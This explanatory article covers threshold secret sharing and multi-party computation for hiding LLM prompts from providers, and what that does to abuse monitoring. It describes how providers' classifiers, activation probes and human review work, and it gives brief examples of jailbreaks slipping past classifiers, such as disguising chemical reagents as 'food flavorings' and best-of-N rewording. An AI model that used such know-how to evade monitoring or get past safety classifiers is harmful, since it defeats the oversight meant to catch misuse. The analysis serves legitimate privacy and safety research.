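# Hiding prompts from AI providers with threshold secret sharing, and what it does to abuse monitoring

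## What does an AI provider see of a prompt, and how does it look for misuse?

Threshold secret sharing is a cryptographic method that splits data among several parties so that at least a set number of them must work together to rebuild it, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Researchers now apply the method to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user's software splits a prompt (the text sent to the model) and the model computes on the pieces, no single company can read it.

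Threshold secret sharing is meant to hide prompts from the AI provider, the company that offers access to the model and ordinarily runs it on its own servers. Hospitals, law firms and banks have obvious reasons to want this. But providers check prompts, mostly by machine, to find users seeking help with malware, fraud or weapons. Much of this abuse monitoring depends on the provider being able to read the text, which secret sharing would prevent.

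### The path of a prompt

Suppose a programmer at a hospital sends a patient's notes to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call another. The programmer's computer encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. Anyone tapping the line gets scrambled data, but *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers a prompt's topic using only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them as the answer streams back.

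TLS protects the prompt only until it reaches a machine on the provider's side that removes the encryption, often a load balancer that spreads requests over many servers. From then on, software on the provider's side can read the text. The machine may belong to a contractor. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption within the chosen region for requests to its US and European addresses. A load balancer can also expose prompts by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of the company's own AI servers, gives the example of engineers who record thousands of users' requests while tracing a fault.

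A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text. The model looks up a long row of numbers for each token and passes the rows through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on them. It produces one token of the answer, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The intermediate results, called activations, sit in the memory of the graphics processors and reflect what the prompt is about. Some of them can remain after the request ends. OpenAI's prompt caching can keep them in encrypted form on the machines with the graphics processors for up to 24 hours, which saves work when later prompts begin the same way.

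The provider cannot keep the prompt encrypted throughout this process because ordinary AI hardware, as Apple puts it, "requires unencrypted access to the user's request". A promise of encryption "in transit and at rest" therefore covers the prompt while it is being sent and stored, but not while the model is processing it.

Finally, the service sends back the answer, again under TLS, and writes its records. Some records serve the customer, such as a saved conversation that the next message can refer to, and others are for abuse monitoring. Staff can access prompts in these records, and a few administrators can also access them on running machines so that they can repair the service during an outage. Apple's engineers worry that an administrator might copy user data by mistake while repairing a server, and that ransomware gangs might steal administrators' passwords to copy it deliberately.

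### The layers of abuse monitoring

The earliest layer is in the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes misuse specialists working with the people who train Claude so that it recognises attempts to write malicious code or plan harm. The model produces a refusal through the same computation as an answer, so no second program has to read the prompt. Users can sometimes get around the training with a specially worded prompt, called a jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

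A classifier is a program that scores a text for signs of misuse and flags it if the score is above a set level. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. When one of them flags a text, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, or stop the answer. To detect images of child sexual abuse, providers also use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with fingerprints of known material.

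Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how these programs have changed. The company's first version read prompts and answers separately. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7%, and attackers found ways around it. Some told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that read it without the prompt. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but required 50% more computation.

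The version that Anthropic settled on needs less computation because it starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the model has to compute anyway. The probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the heavier classifier. The system adds about 1% to computation, and during a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability. OpenAI also added classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6. The provider's least computationally demanding check for misuse now needs access to the model's activations as well as the words of the prompt, so a scheme that hides the prompt properly has to hide both.

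Checking each exchange separately misses some misuse, because the individual requests can look innocent. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries the same forbidden request in hundreds of slightly different wordings and needs only one to succeed. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be just as hard to detect from a single request. To find such patterns, the provider has to compare requests over time, which requires keeping some record after each request is finished.

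Providers make the comparison in different ways. Anthropic uses a model to summarize each interaction, then analyses the summaries to find accounts that cause concern, a method it calls hierarchical summarization. It introduced this method for Claude's ability to operate a computer, where people then review the flagged users. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe the content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. Providers can detect some signals without reading any content. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, which show up in the metadata (the account, payment, time, network address, and number and size of requests).

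Human reviewers see few prompts, and only after automated screening, but they see those prompts in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. At Microsoft, another AI model reviews flagged prompts first by default, and an employee reviews them if the model's confidence is too low. The employee works from a specially secured computer, needs a manager's approval for access and, according to Microsoft, retrieves individual prompts by their request numbers.

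OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and account closures as penalties for misuse, with a right of appeal. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft and Google normally write to a business customer first and allow time to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. An appeal, like a ban, depends on what the user wrote, so somebody has to be able to produce the text.

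American law mostly leaves these checks up to the provider. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies from looking into their users' communications, but de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists exceptions wide enough to allow abuse monitoring, including user consent and the protection of the provider's own rights and property. Providers must report child sexual abuse material once they find it, but they don't have to look for it, so this reporting law alone would not stop a provider from making users' prompts unreadable to itself.

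### What providers keep by default

The rules on logs differ between companies and between products of the same company. The table draws on OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's abuse monitoring rules for its cloud customers. All three sources concern business customers and developers.

| Service | What the provider keeps | Usual limit | Main exceptions |
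|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs that may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, for nearly all features | 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can keep their content out |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, but only after a classifier flags suspicious activity | 90 days | No logging by default for customers with a negotiated master agreement |
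| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Some customers can opt out, if the model's developer approves |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content and 7 years for classifier scores |

By default, OpenAI logs almost all traffic and keeps it for a month, so an investigator who learns of a new kind of attack can search the past month for it. Google ordinarily keeps less, but keeps it for longer. If its classifier doesn't flag the hospital programmer's prompt when it arrives, abuse monitoring keeps no copy. That is better for the programmer, but investigators may have nothing to compare if an attack is made up of requests that each look unremarkable. Google does not apply this lighter rule to the strongest models. It logs every exchange with models it classes as Advanced AI, including all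 versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra. It also reserves the right to log prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a Google model with looser limits on cybersecurity work.

### Four promises about privacy

Companies use "private" to describe quite different commitments. Andrew Ng's *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI* (2024) sorts these into levels, from no guarantees to a service whose operator cannot access the data under any circumstances. For abuse monitoring, it helps to distinguish four promises: the provider will not train on prompts, will not store them, will not let its staff read them, or cannot read them.

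A provider that promises not to train on a customer's data may still store it. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer agrees, but it keeps that data in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Consumers who use Claude can stop their chats from being used for training, but Anthropic may still keep a flagged chat for two years.

A promise not to store data is usually called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. This helps protect customers from anyone who seeks the data later. When a court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had none of their data to preserve. But the provider's machines still read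 the prompt during processing, and automated safety systems evaluate each interaction. Afterwards, Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for customers with zero retention, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse so that a person can check them.

A provider can promise that its staff won't read prompts and still scan them with software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a company's systems may still have access to data its employees cannot see, since a program has to decrypt text to scan it. This distinction was at the centre of a dispute between AI companies and their business customers in 2026. Under Microsoft's terms, an approved customer can have storage and human review switched off, but Microsoft may still review prompts automatically as they arrive, and may restrict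 the customer's access if it detects severe or repeated abuse.

Only the promise that the provider is unable to read prompts keeps them hidden from it. Ng's examples are a model running on one's own laptop and an encrypted messenger such as Signal, whose operator may see who writes to whom, when, and how much, but never the message. The other three promises require the customer to trust the company to keep its word, keep intruders out and not change its policy. A provider that cannot read a prompt cannot reveal it to a court, a thief or a curious employee, and for the same reason cannot run a classifier on it in the ordinary way.

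### Ways to make a provider blind

The simplest way to hide a prompt from the provider is to run the model on the user's own machine, so that the prompt never leaves it. This works only for models small enough to run there. Apple uses this method where it can, but sends more demanding requests to larger models in data centres.

Those data centres rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep out the machine's operator and can prove to the user's device which program they run. The prompt is readable inside the protected area, so privacy depends on the hardware and the published program. Apple built its first version on its own chips, and in 2026 *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's graphics processors.

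Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and only the user holds the key. But it is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation ...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a 128-token input, perhaps a hundred words, through a small model took 366 seconds on a top-end graphics processor.

Secret sharing instead divides the prompt among several parties. The hospital programmer's computer turns each number in the tokenized prompt into, say, three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three organisations. Each of these numbers is a share, and the party that stores it and computes on it is a holder. Because of how the computer draws the random numbers, a single share reveals nothing about the original number, however much computing power its holder has. The holders then run the model together using secure multi-party computation,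 a family of methods for computing a function of data that none of the parties can see. Each holder ends up with a share of the answer, and the programmer's computer combines these shares into readable text.

In such an arrangement, n is the number of holders and T is the largest number of them who can pool their shares and still learn nothing. With three holders and T equal to one, any single holder learns nothing and any two can rebuild the prompt. Cryptographers use "collusion" for any event that brings the shares together, including a court order served on two holders or an intruder breaking into both. Fan and colleagues count relying on holders not to collude among the drawbacks of multi-party systems, along with the large amount of data that the parties have to exchange while the model runs.

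Cryptographers also distinguish holders by how they behave during the computation. A semi-honest holder, also known as honest-but-curious, follows the procedure correctly but tries to learn what it can from the numbers it handles. A malicious holder may depart from the procedure, for instance by sending the others false values, which can make the answer wrong and, in some protocols, trick the others into leaking information. Protection against malicious holders adds more overhead, and many published systems leave it out. Semi-honest holders can still collude, because two of them can follow the procedure correctly and compare their shares afterwards.

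In the programmer's case, the provider may well be one of the three holders, since it owns the model. It would still know which account sent the request, when, and roughly how long the prompt was. In place of the patient's notes, it would have only a list of random-looking numbers to log and run its classifiers on.

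## How does threshold secret sharing hide a prompt from up to T holders?

The hospital programmer's computer has to turn each token number into several numbers that each look random on their own but give the token back when enough of them are combined. Two mathematicians found ways to do this in 1979. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up the papers of a secret project so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but everyone else can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Adi Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial, so that each scientist needs only one number, no longer than the secret itself.

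George Blakley presented a geometric solution at a conference in June 1979, a month after MIT issued Shamir's paper as a memo. As Karnin, Greene and Hellman explain in *On Secret Sharing Systems* (1983), each of Blakley's shares describes a plane, and the secret is the point where the planes meet. Two planes in ordinary space meet along a line, so finding the point requires a third. Shamir considered Blakley's method somewhat less efficient than his own polynomial method, which the rest of this section follows.

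### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Shamir's scheme uses only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and its arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3, because 100 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. Subtraction wraps around too, so 5 − 10 is 92. Multiplication also keeps only the remainder after the usual product is divided by p.

Fractions are not allowed, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when the two are multiplied together. The inverse of 2 modulo 97 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves 1 when divided by 97. So 71 divided by 2 is 71 × 49 = 3,479, which leaves 84. As a check, 2 × 84 = 168, which leaves 71.

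The modulus has to be prime so that every number except 0 has an inverse, a number it can be multiplied by to give 1. Modulo 6, for example, 2 has no inverse because its multiples are only 0, 2 and 4. The numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, which is a finite set where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0. The algebraic rules the scheme needs hold in any finite field. The most important is that a polynomial of degree T has at most T roots.

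### Splitting and rebuilding a number

To share a secret s so that any T holders learn nothing, the user's computer draws T random numbers a₁, a₂, …, a_T, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to p − 1. It then forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a_Tx^T (mod p)

and sends holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on up to holder n. Nobody receives f(0), which is the secret. The prime has to be larger than n, so that each holder has a different point, and larger than any secret the user might want to share.

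For T = 1, the polynomial is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Lines through a single known point can cross the axis at any height, but two known points determine the line. For T = 2, the curve is a parabola, and three points determine it.

Suppose p = 97, T = 2, n = 5 and the secret is 42, and the computer has drawn 15 and 8 at random. The polynomial is then 42 + 15x + 8x².

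| Holder | Value in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 104 | 7 |
| 3 | 159 | 62 |
| 4 | 230 | 36 |
| 5 | 317 | 26 |

Any three holders can rebuild the secret with a formula known as Lagrange interpolation. If the holders numbered xᵢ pool their shares yᵢ, then

s = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ (mod p), where λᵢ is the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all the other holders j in the group.

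The weights λᵢ depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can compute them in advance. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are (2/1) × (3/2) = 3, (1/−1) × (3/1) = −3 and (1/−2) × (2/−1) = 1. The weighted sum of their shares is 3·65 − 3·7 + 62 = 236, which reduces to the secret, 42, modulo 97.

Any other group of three holders gets the same answer with different weights. For holders 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 8/3, −2 and 1/3. The inverse of 3 modulo 97 is 65, so these become 35, −2 and 65. The sum 35·65 − 2·7 + 65·36 is 4,601, which is again 42 modulo 97. With five holders and T = 2, two can be offline and the other three can still rebuild the secret.

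The middle column of the table shows why the arithmetic has to wrap around. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2 would receive 104, which is the secret plus twice one whole number plus four times another. Both added terms are even, so holder 2 could conclude that the secret is even. Holder 1 would receive 65 and know that the secret is at most 65, since the computer only added to it. Working modulo 97 removes both clues, because subtracting 97 turns even numbers into odd ones and large numbers into small ones.

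### Why T shares reveal nothing

Suppose holders 1 and 2 compare their shares, 65 and 7, and test whether the secret could be 0. The polynomial 78x + 84x² has constant term 0 and passes through both of their points. At x = 1 it gives 162, which is 65 mod 97, and at x = 2 it gives 492, which is 7 mod 97. So 0 fits their shares as well as 42 does. If they try 1, they find 1 + 28x + 36x². Exactly one polynomial fits for each of the 97 possible secrets.

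The rebuilding formula also shows this. Holders 1 and 2 can compute their part of the sum, 3·65 − 3·7 = 174, which is 77 modulo 97, so they know the secret is 77 plus holder 3's share. But to them that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, so the secret could be any of those numbers too.

The same steps prove the general case. Any T holders have shares y₁ to y_T at points x₁ to x_T. Adding the point (0, s′) for any candidate secret s′ gives T + 1 points with different x-values. Lagrange interpolation produces a polynomial of degree at most T through all of them. This polynomial is unique, because the difference between two such polynomials would have degree at most T and T + 1 roots, and only the zero polynomial has that many. So for each s′, exactly one choice of the random numbers a₁ to a_T produces the holders' shares. All p^T choices are equally likely, so the probability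 of these shares is 1/p^T whatever the secret is.

Every secret would have produced these T shares with the same probability, so seeing them gives no reason to favour one secret over another. The shares are statistically independent of the secret. The same is true of fewer than T shares, because discarding a share cannot add information.

The proof works only if each random number can take every value, including 0. Rejecting 0 as the number in front of x², to make sure the polynomial has degree 2, would leak information. The only polynomial through the first two points with constant term 26 is 26 + 39x, which has no x² term, so holders 1 and 2 could rule out 26.

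Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* named this kind of secrecy long before 1979. It called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted text does not change an eavesdropper's estimate of how likely each message is, whatever that estimate was. Similarly, a holder who knows that a request comes from a hospital may guess that the prompt mentions a patient, and the shares do not change how likely that is. Shannon also assumed that the eavesdropper knows how the system works. In Shamir's scheme, the holders can likewise know p, T, n and the formulas, and lack only the random numbers.

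The guarantee can also be written as I(secret; T shares) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. If the secret is equally likely to be any of 97 numbers, the uncertainty about it is about 6.6 bits. It is still 6.6 bits after someone sees two shares, and falls to zero with the third.

Because the mutual information is exactly zero, more computing power doesn't help the holders, so the guarantee is information-theoretic. An attacker with unlimited computing power who listed every polynomial that fits the shares would find one for each possible secret. Most everyday encryption, including TLS, is weaker in principle because the intercepted data usually does determine the message, and only the difficulty of computing it protects the user.

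Threshold secret sharing also gives a stronger guarantee than other ways of obscuring a prompt. Some systems run the first part of a language model on the user's device and send the resulting activations to a server, but attackers can reconstruct prompts from those activations. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that existing defences, such as added noise, lack principled guarantees. It proposes a defence that measures the leak as mutual information and balances reducing it against keeping the data useful to the model. The method cut the recovery of sensitive tokens by up to 35 percentage points relative to common ones, but an attacker still recovers some of the prompt.

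### The one-time pad and additive sharing

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages. The one-time pad meets this condition by adding a fresh random number to each letter of a message. It can be seen as secret sharing between two holders, where one has the random numbers and the other has the encrypted text. They need both lists to recover the message, because either list alone reveals nothing about what the message says.

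Shamir's scheme also needs many random numbers. It uses T of them for each secret number, so hiding a thousand tokens from any two holders takes two thousand. A one-time pad is awkward because the sender must also get the random numbers safely to the person who will read the message. The hospital doesn't have this problem because the same computer splits the prompt and reads the answer, so it can delete the random numbers as soon as it has made the shares.

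Additive sharing extends the one-time pad to any number of holders. The computer draws a random share for every holder but one, then chooses the last share so that they all add up to the secret. Working modulo 97, it could split 42 into 11, 80, 53, 29 and 63, which add up to 236, or 42 modulo 97. Any four of the five holders learn nothing about the secret, even if they pool their shares, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 96. With n holders, T is therefore n − 1, the highest it can be.

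The drawback is that all n shares are needed to recover the secret. Karnin and colleagues considered cryptographic keys stored on punch cards in safe deposit boxes, where losing one card would mean losing the key. They called this the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats the cards. If an AI service were split between five companies in this way, an outage at any one of them would stop every request.

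Additive sharing requires no division, so its modulus need not be prime. Programmers can use 2⁶⁴, where 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor already wraps around. This helps explain why designers of systems that run language models on shares often prefer it. *PermLLM* (2024) splits each number into additive shares between two parties, and *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses additive sharing.

A small change lets additive sharing tolerate a missing holder. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three random pieces that add up to it and gives each of three holders two of them. The first holder has pieces 0 and 1, the second has 1 and 2, and the third has 2 and 0. Each holder learns nothing because it lacks one piece, and any two holders have all three pieces between them. This gives n = 3 and T = 1, as in the hospital example, but each holder stores two numbers per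 secret rather than one.

For larger groups this method soon becomes impractical, because it needs as many pieces as the scientists' cabinet needed padlocks. If any six of eleven holders must be able to rebuild the secret, there are 462 pieces, and each holder stores 252 of them. In Shamir's scheme each holder still stores one number.

### Splitting a prompt

The tokenizer turns a prompt into a list of whole numbers, so the user's software can share it one token at a time. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". In one of the numbering schemes OpenAI's models use, these become 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0.

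That scheme has roughly 100,000 tokens, so the prime has to be larger; 131,071 will do. With three holders and T = 1, the software draws one random number r for each token s and sends out s + r, s + 2r and s + 3r. One possible result is this:

| Token | Number | Random r | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "t" | 83 | 90412 | 90495 | 49836 | 9177 |
| "ik" | 1609 | 17733 | 19342 | 37075 | 54808 |
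| "token" | 5963 | 128006 | 2898 | 130904 | 127839 |
| " is" | 374 | 55291 | 55665 | 110956 | 35176 |
| " great" | 2294 | 71860 | 74154 | 14943 | 86803 |
| "!" | 0 | 104518 | 104518 | 77965 | 51412 |

Each holder receives only its own column. Holders 1 and 2 together can recover a token by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. For " is", that gives 2·55665 − 110956 = 374. Holder 1's column alone could belong to any six-token sentence, including a dangerous request.

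Some systems share each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary, because this makes it easier to look up the token's row of numbers using shares. According to Dong and colleagues, an earlier system called MPCFormer makes the user's software create this list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the software must share 100,000 numbers per token instead of one. PUMA accepts a share of the plain token number and has the holders build the list together, which shifts work from the user's software to the holders.

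The software must draw new random numbers for every token. If it drew 55291 once and used it throughout, Holder 1's column would be the list of tokens with 55291 added to each. This is a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. A repeated word would show up as a repeated share, and the holder could try every possible shift until the text made sense. In Shannon's English example with 26 possible shifts, only the correct one was still plausible after five letters. Here there are 131,071 shifts, which a computer can try in moments. A larger T wouldn't help, since reusing two random numbers also adds the same amount to every token that a given holder sees.

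Karnin and colleagues proved that each share must carry at least as much information as the secret, which rules out saving data by using smaller shares. They also found that one set of shares can protect several secrets at once. A group just below the threshold then still learns nothing about any single secret, but may learn something about two of them taken together. That might be acceptable for unrelated passwords, but neighbouring words in a sentence depend on each other, so a clue about a pair of tokens could reveal both.

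### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem protects the prompt against at most T holders. In the five-holder example, two companies that pool their shares learn nothing about the prompt, but with a third share they can read all of it. The limit applies to the number of shares, not companies. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares so that the president could sign cheques alone, and a firm that secretly controls several holders likewise has several shares. Holders that keep their shares can pool them years later, unless they have since replaced them by a method that makes the old ones useless.

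Shares normally travel to the holders over the internet under TLS, so someone who records the traffic to T + 1 holders and later breaks that encryption can rebuild the prompt. The information-theoretic guarantee applies to what the holders see, but the connections are only as safe as TLS.

The proof depends on the random numbers. Bellare, Dai and Rogaway (2020), in *Reimagining Secret Sharing*, point out that random number generators often fail, through programming errors or because a device has no good source of randomness. Keeping the random numbers is also dangerous, because anyone who finds 15 and 8 on the user's computer and obtains the single share 65 can calculate 65 − 15 − 8 = 42. Even a sound implementation usually uses a cryptographic program to stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. An attacker with unlimited computing power could in principle work back to the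 seed, so in practice the guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem. Using true randomness for the whole stream would remove this weakness but require collecting much more of it.

The number of shares reveals the length of the prompt, and their arrival reveals when it was sent. Shannon noticed in 1949 that an eavesdropper who cannot read a message still learns that somebody sent one. Length and timing can also reveal a prompt's topic, and the topic-guessing attack in *Whisper Leak* works even on providers that send several tokens at a time. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can estimate the number of tokens in a packet and their total length in characters.

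Each holder receives one share per token, so it knows how many tokens the prompt contains. It does not learn how many characters they contain, because a share of "!" takes up as much space as a share of a long word. To counter eavesdroppers, Shannon suggested sending encrypted blanks when there was nothing to say. The user's software could similarly pad every prompt to the same length and send dummy prompts at regular times, but the holders would then have to run the model on all the padding.

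Secrecy does not protect against false shares. If holder 3 in the first example reports 63 instead of 62, the first three holders rebuild 43 instead of 42, with no sign that anything is wrong. Bellare and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls one share may be able to choose the result. Suppose holder 2 guesses correctly that a token is " is" and knows that the user will combine its share with holder 1's. By lowering its share by 1,920, holder 2 can change the token to " great" without learning anything from the other holders.

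Spare shares can expose such changes. Hu and Cadambe (2025), in *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication with Erasures and Adversaries*, note that Shamir's scheme is rooted in Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundant data so that a receiver can correct errors. To correct A false shares, the user needs T + 1 + 2A shares. When T = 2, five shares are enough to correct one false share. Only one polynomial of degree 2 or less will pass through at least four of the five points, and it gives the right secret. The hospital's three holders with T = 1 are one short. If one of them lies, the programmer's computer can detect that the three points are not on a straight line, but not which one is wrong.

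Finally, the prompt is readable on the user's own machine before the software splits it, and the answer is readable there after the software combines the shares. Malicious software on the hospital computer could copy both, however many holders there are. The splitting program could also copy them, which is a particular concern if the AI provider writes it and can update it at any time.

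## How can a language model compute on a prompt that no holder can read?

Three holders could store the hospital's prompt as shares without any of them learning any of it. To answer the programmer, they also have to do the model's arithmetic on those shares without rebuilding the prompt.

*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) showed that holders can compute any function of an input that none of them can read. It expressed the function as a series of additions and multiplications in a finite field and gave the holders a procedure for each operation. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) later gave the full security proof.

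### Sums and public multipliers

Suppose the user's computer shares the secrets 5 and 7 modulo 97 with T = 1, using the lines 5 + 3x and 7 + 2x. Each holder can combine its two shares without contacting anyone.

| Holder | Share of 5 | Share of 7 | Sum of the two | 4 × the first + 10 × the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 57 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 89 |

The sums 17, 22 and 27 lie on the line 12 + 5x, so they are valid shares of 12. The last column lies on 90 + 32x modulo 97, and 90 is 4 × 5 + 10 × 7. Adding two lines, or multiplying a line by a known number, gives another line, and the same goes for polynomials of any degree.

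Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of weighted sums like the one in the last column. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are mostly arranged in large tables called matrices, and multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix means computing many of these sums. If every holder knows the weights, the holders can therefore multiply a shared list by a weight matrix without exchanging messages. This works for any number of holders and any T up to n − 1.

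### Multiplying two shared numbers

A model also has to multiply secrets by each other. If each holder multiplies its share of 5 by its share of 7, the results modulo 97 are 72, 24 and 85. These lie on the parabola 35 + 31x + 6x² rather than on a line, because the product of two lines is a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, so the three holders together can still recover the product. The rebuilding formula for holders 1, 2 and 3 gives 3·72 − 3·24 + 85 = 229, which is 35 modulo 97.

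Multiplying two polynomials of degree T gives one of degree 2T, which takes 2T + 1 shares to determine. The number of holders, n, must therefore be at least 2T + 1, so any colluding group of T is a minority. Three holders can protect against one curious holder, and five against two. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that no other procedure avoids this limit in general. If the secrecy has to hold against unlimited computing power, even two parties with one secret bit each cannot compute whether at least one of the bits is 1 without leaking some information.

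Each further multiplication raises the degree again, and one remedy is to add more holders. *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication* (Hu and Cadambe, 2026) gives the number needed to multiply M secrets in a single round as MT + 1. Squaring a number ten times in a row multiplies together 1,024 copies of it, which would take 1,025 holders even with T = 1. A language model has tens of layers with several multiplications of secrets in each, so the holders have to bring the degree back down as they go.

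In the simplest method, each holder splits its product share as if it were a new secret. Each row below shows one holder splitting its share with a fresh random line and sending out the pieces. Each holder then applies the weights 3, −3 and 1 to the column it received.

| | Holder 1 has | Holder 2 has | Holder 3 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 splits 72 using 72 + 10x | 82 | 92 | 5 |
| Holder 2 splits 24 using 24 + 50x | 74 | 27 | 77 |
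| Holder 3 splits 85 using 85 + 20x | 8 | 28 | 48 |
| New share | 32 | 29 | 26 |

The new shares lie on the line 35 − 3x, which keeps the product, 35, and has degree 1, so the holders can multiply again. This works because rebuilding a secret is a weighted sum with public weights, which the holders can compute on shares.

*The BGW Protocol*, a set of lecture notes (Kalai, 2025), describes the 1988 procedure in two steps. The holders first randomise the product by adding random polynomials of degree 2T whose value at 0 is 0. They then apply a fixed matrix that removes every term above x^T. Skipping the first step would leak information. If the holders just dropped 6x² from the parabola, holder 1's share would change from 72 to 66, and the difference of 6 is the product of the two original slopes. Holder 1 has the shares 8 and 9, so it could work out that (8 − a)(9 − b) = 6 for the secrets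 a and b, which leaves 96 possible pairs instead of 9,409.

Splitting the product shares again takes n(n − 1) messages of one number each, or six for three holders, and the holders can send them all at once. In the 1988 version as Kalai presents it, every holder writes to every other holder three times, so three holders send 18 messages in three rounds. To multiply a row of 4,096 numbers by a column, each holder can add up its 4,096 product shares locally, and the holders then reduce the degree of the total once instead of doing so for every product. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) uses Shamir-based multiplication as its benchmark for ordinary matrices, partly because it needs little communication.

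All this assumes semi-honest holders. A malicious holder could send out pieces that do not lie on a line, which would spoil the error correction. Kalai's notes describe a fix: each holder proves that its pieces fit a polynomial of the right degree. The procedure then tolerates fewer than n/3 malicious holders, so protecting against one takes four holders rather than three.

### Beaver's triples

Donald Beaver proposed a different method in 1991, which moves most of the work to before the prompt arrives. The holders start with shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and none of the holders knows any of them. To multiply secrets x and y, they rebuild d = x − a and e = y − b in the open. These two numbers reveal nothing, because a and b hide x and y as a one-time pad would. The product is then

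xy = c + db + ea + de.

Since d and e are now public, this is only a weighted sum of shared numbers plus a known number. With a = 60 and b = 20, c is 1,200, or 36 modulo 97. For x = 5 and y = 7, the holders see d = 42 and e = 84. The formula gives 36 + 42·20 + 84·60 + 42·84 = 9,444, which is again 35 modulo 97.

Each multiplication takes one round in which every holder reveals its shares of two numbers. With two holders, four numbers cross the network. *Learning-Augmented Perfectly Secure Collaborative Matrix Multiplication* (He, Deylam Salehi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula also works for whole matrices. The holders can use each triple only once, just as the user's software needs new random numbers for every token. A long answer uses a very large number of triples, and Hu and Cadambe consider preparing them impractical in many settings.

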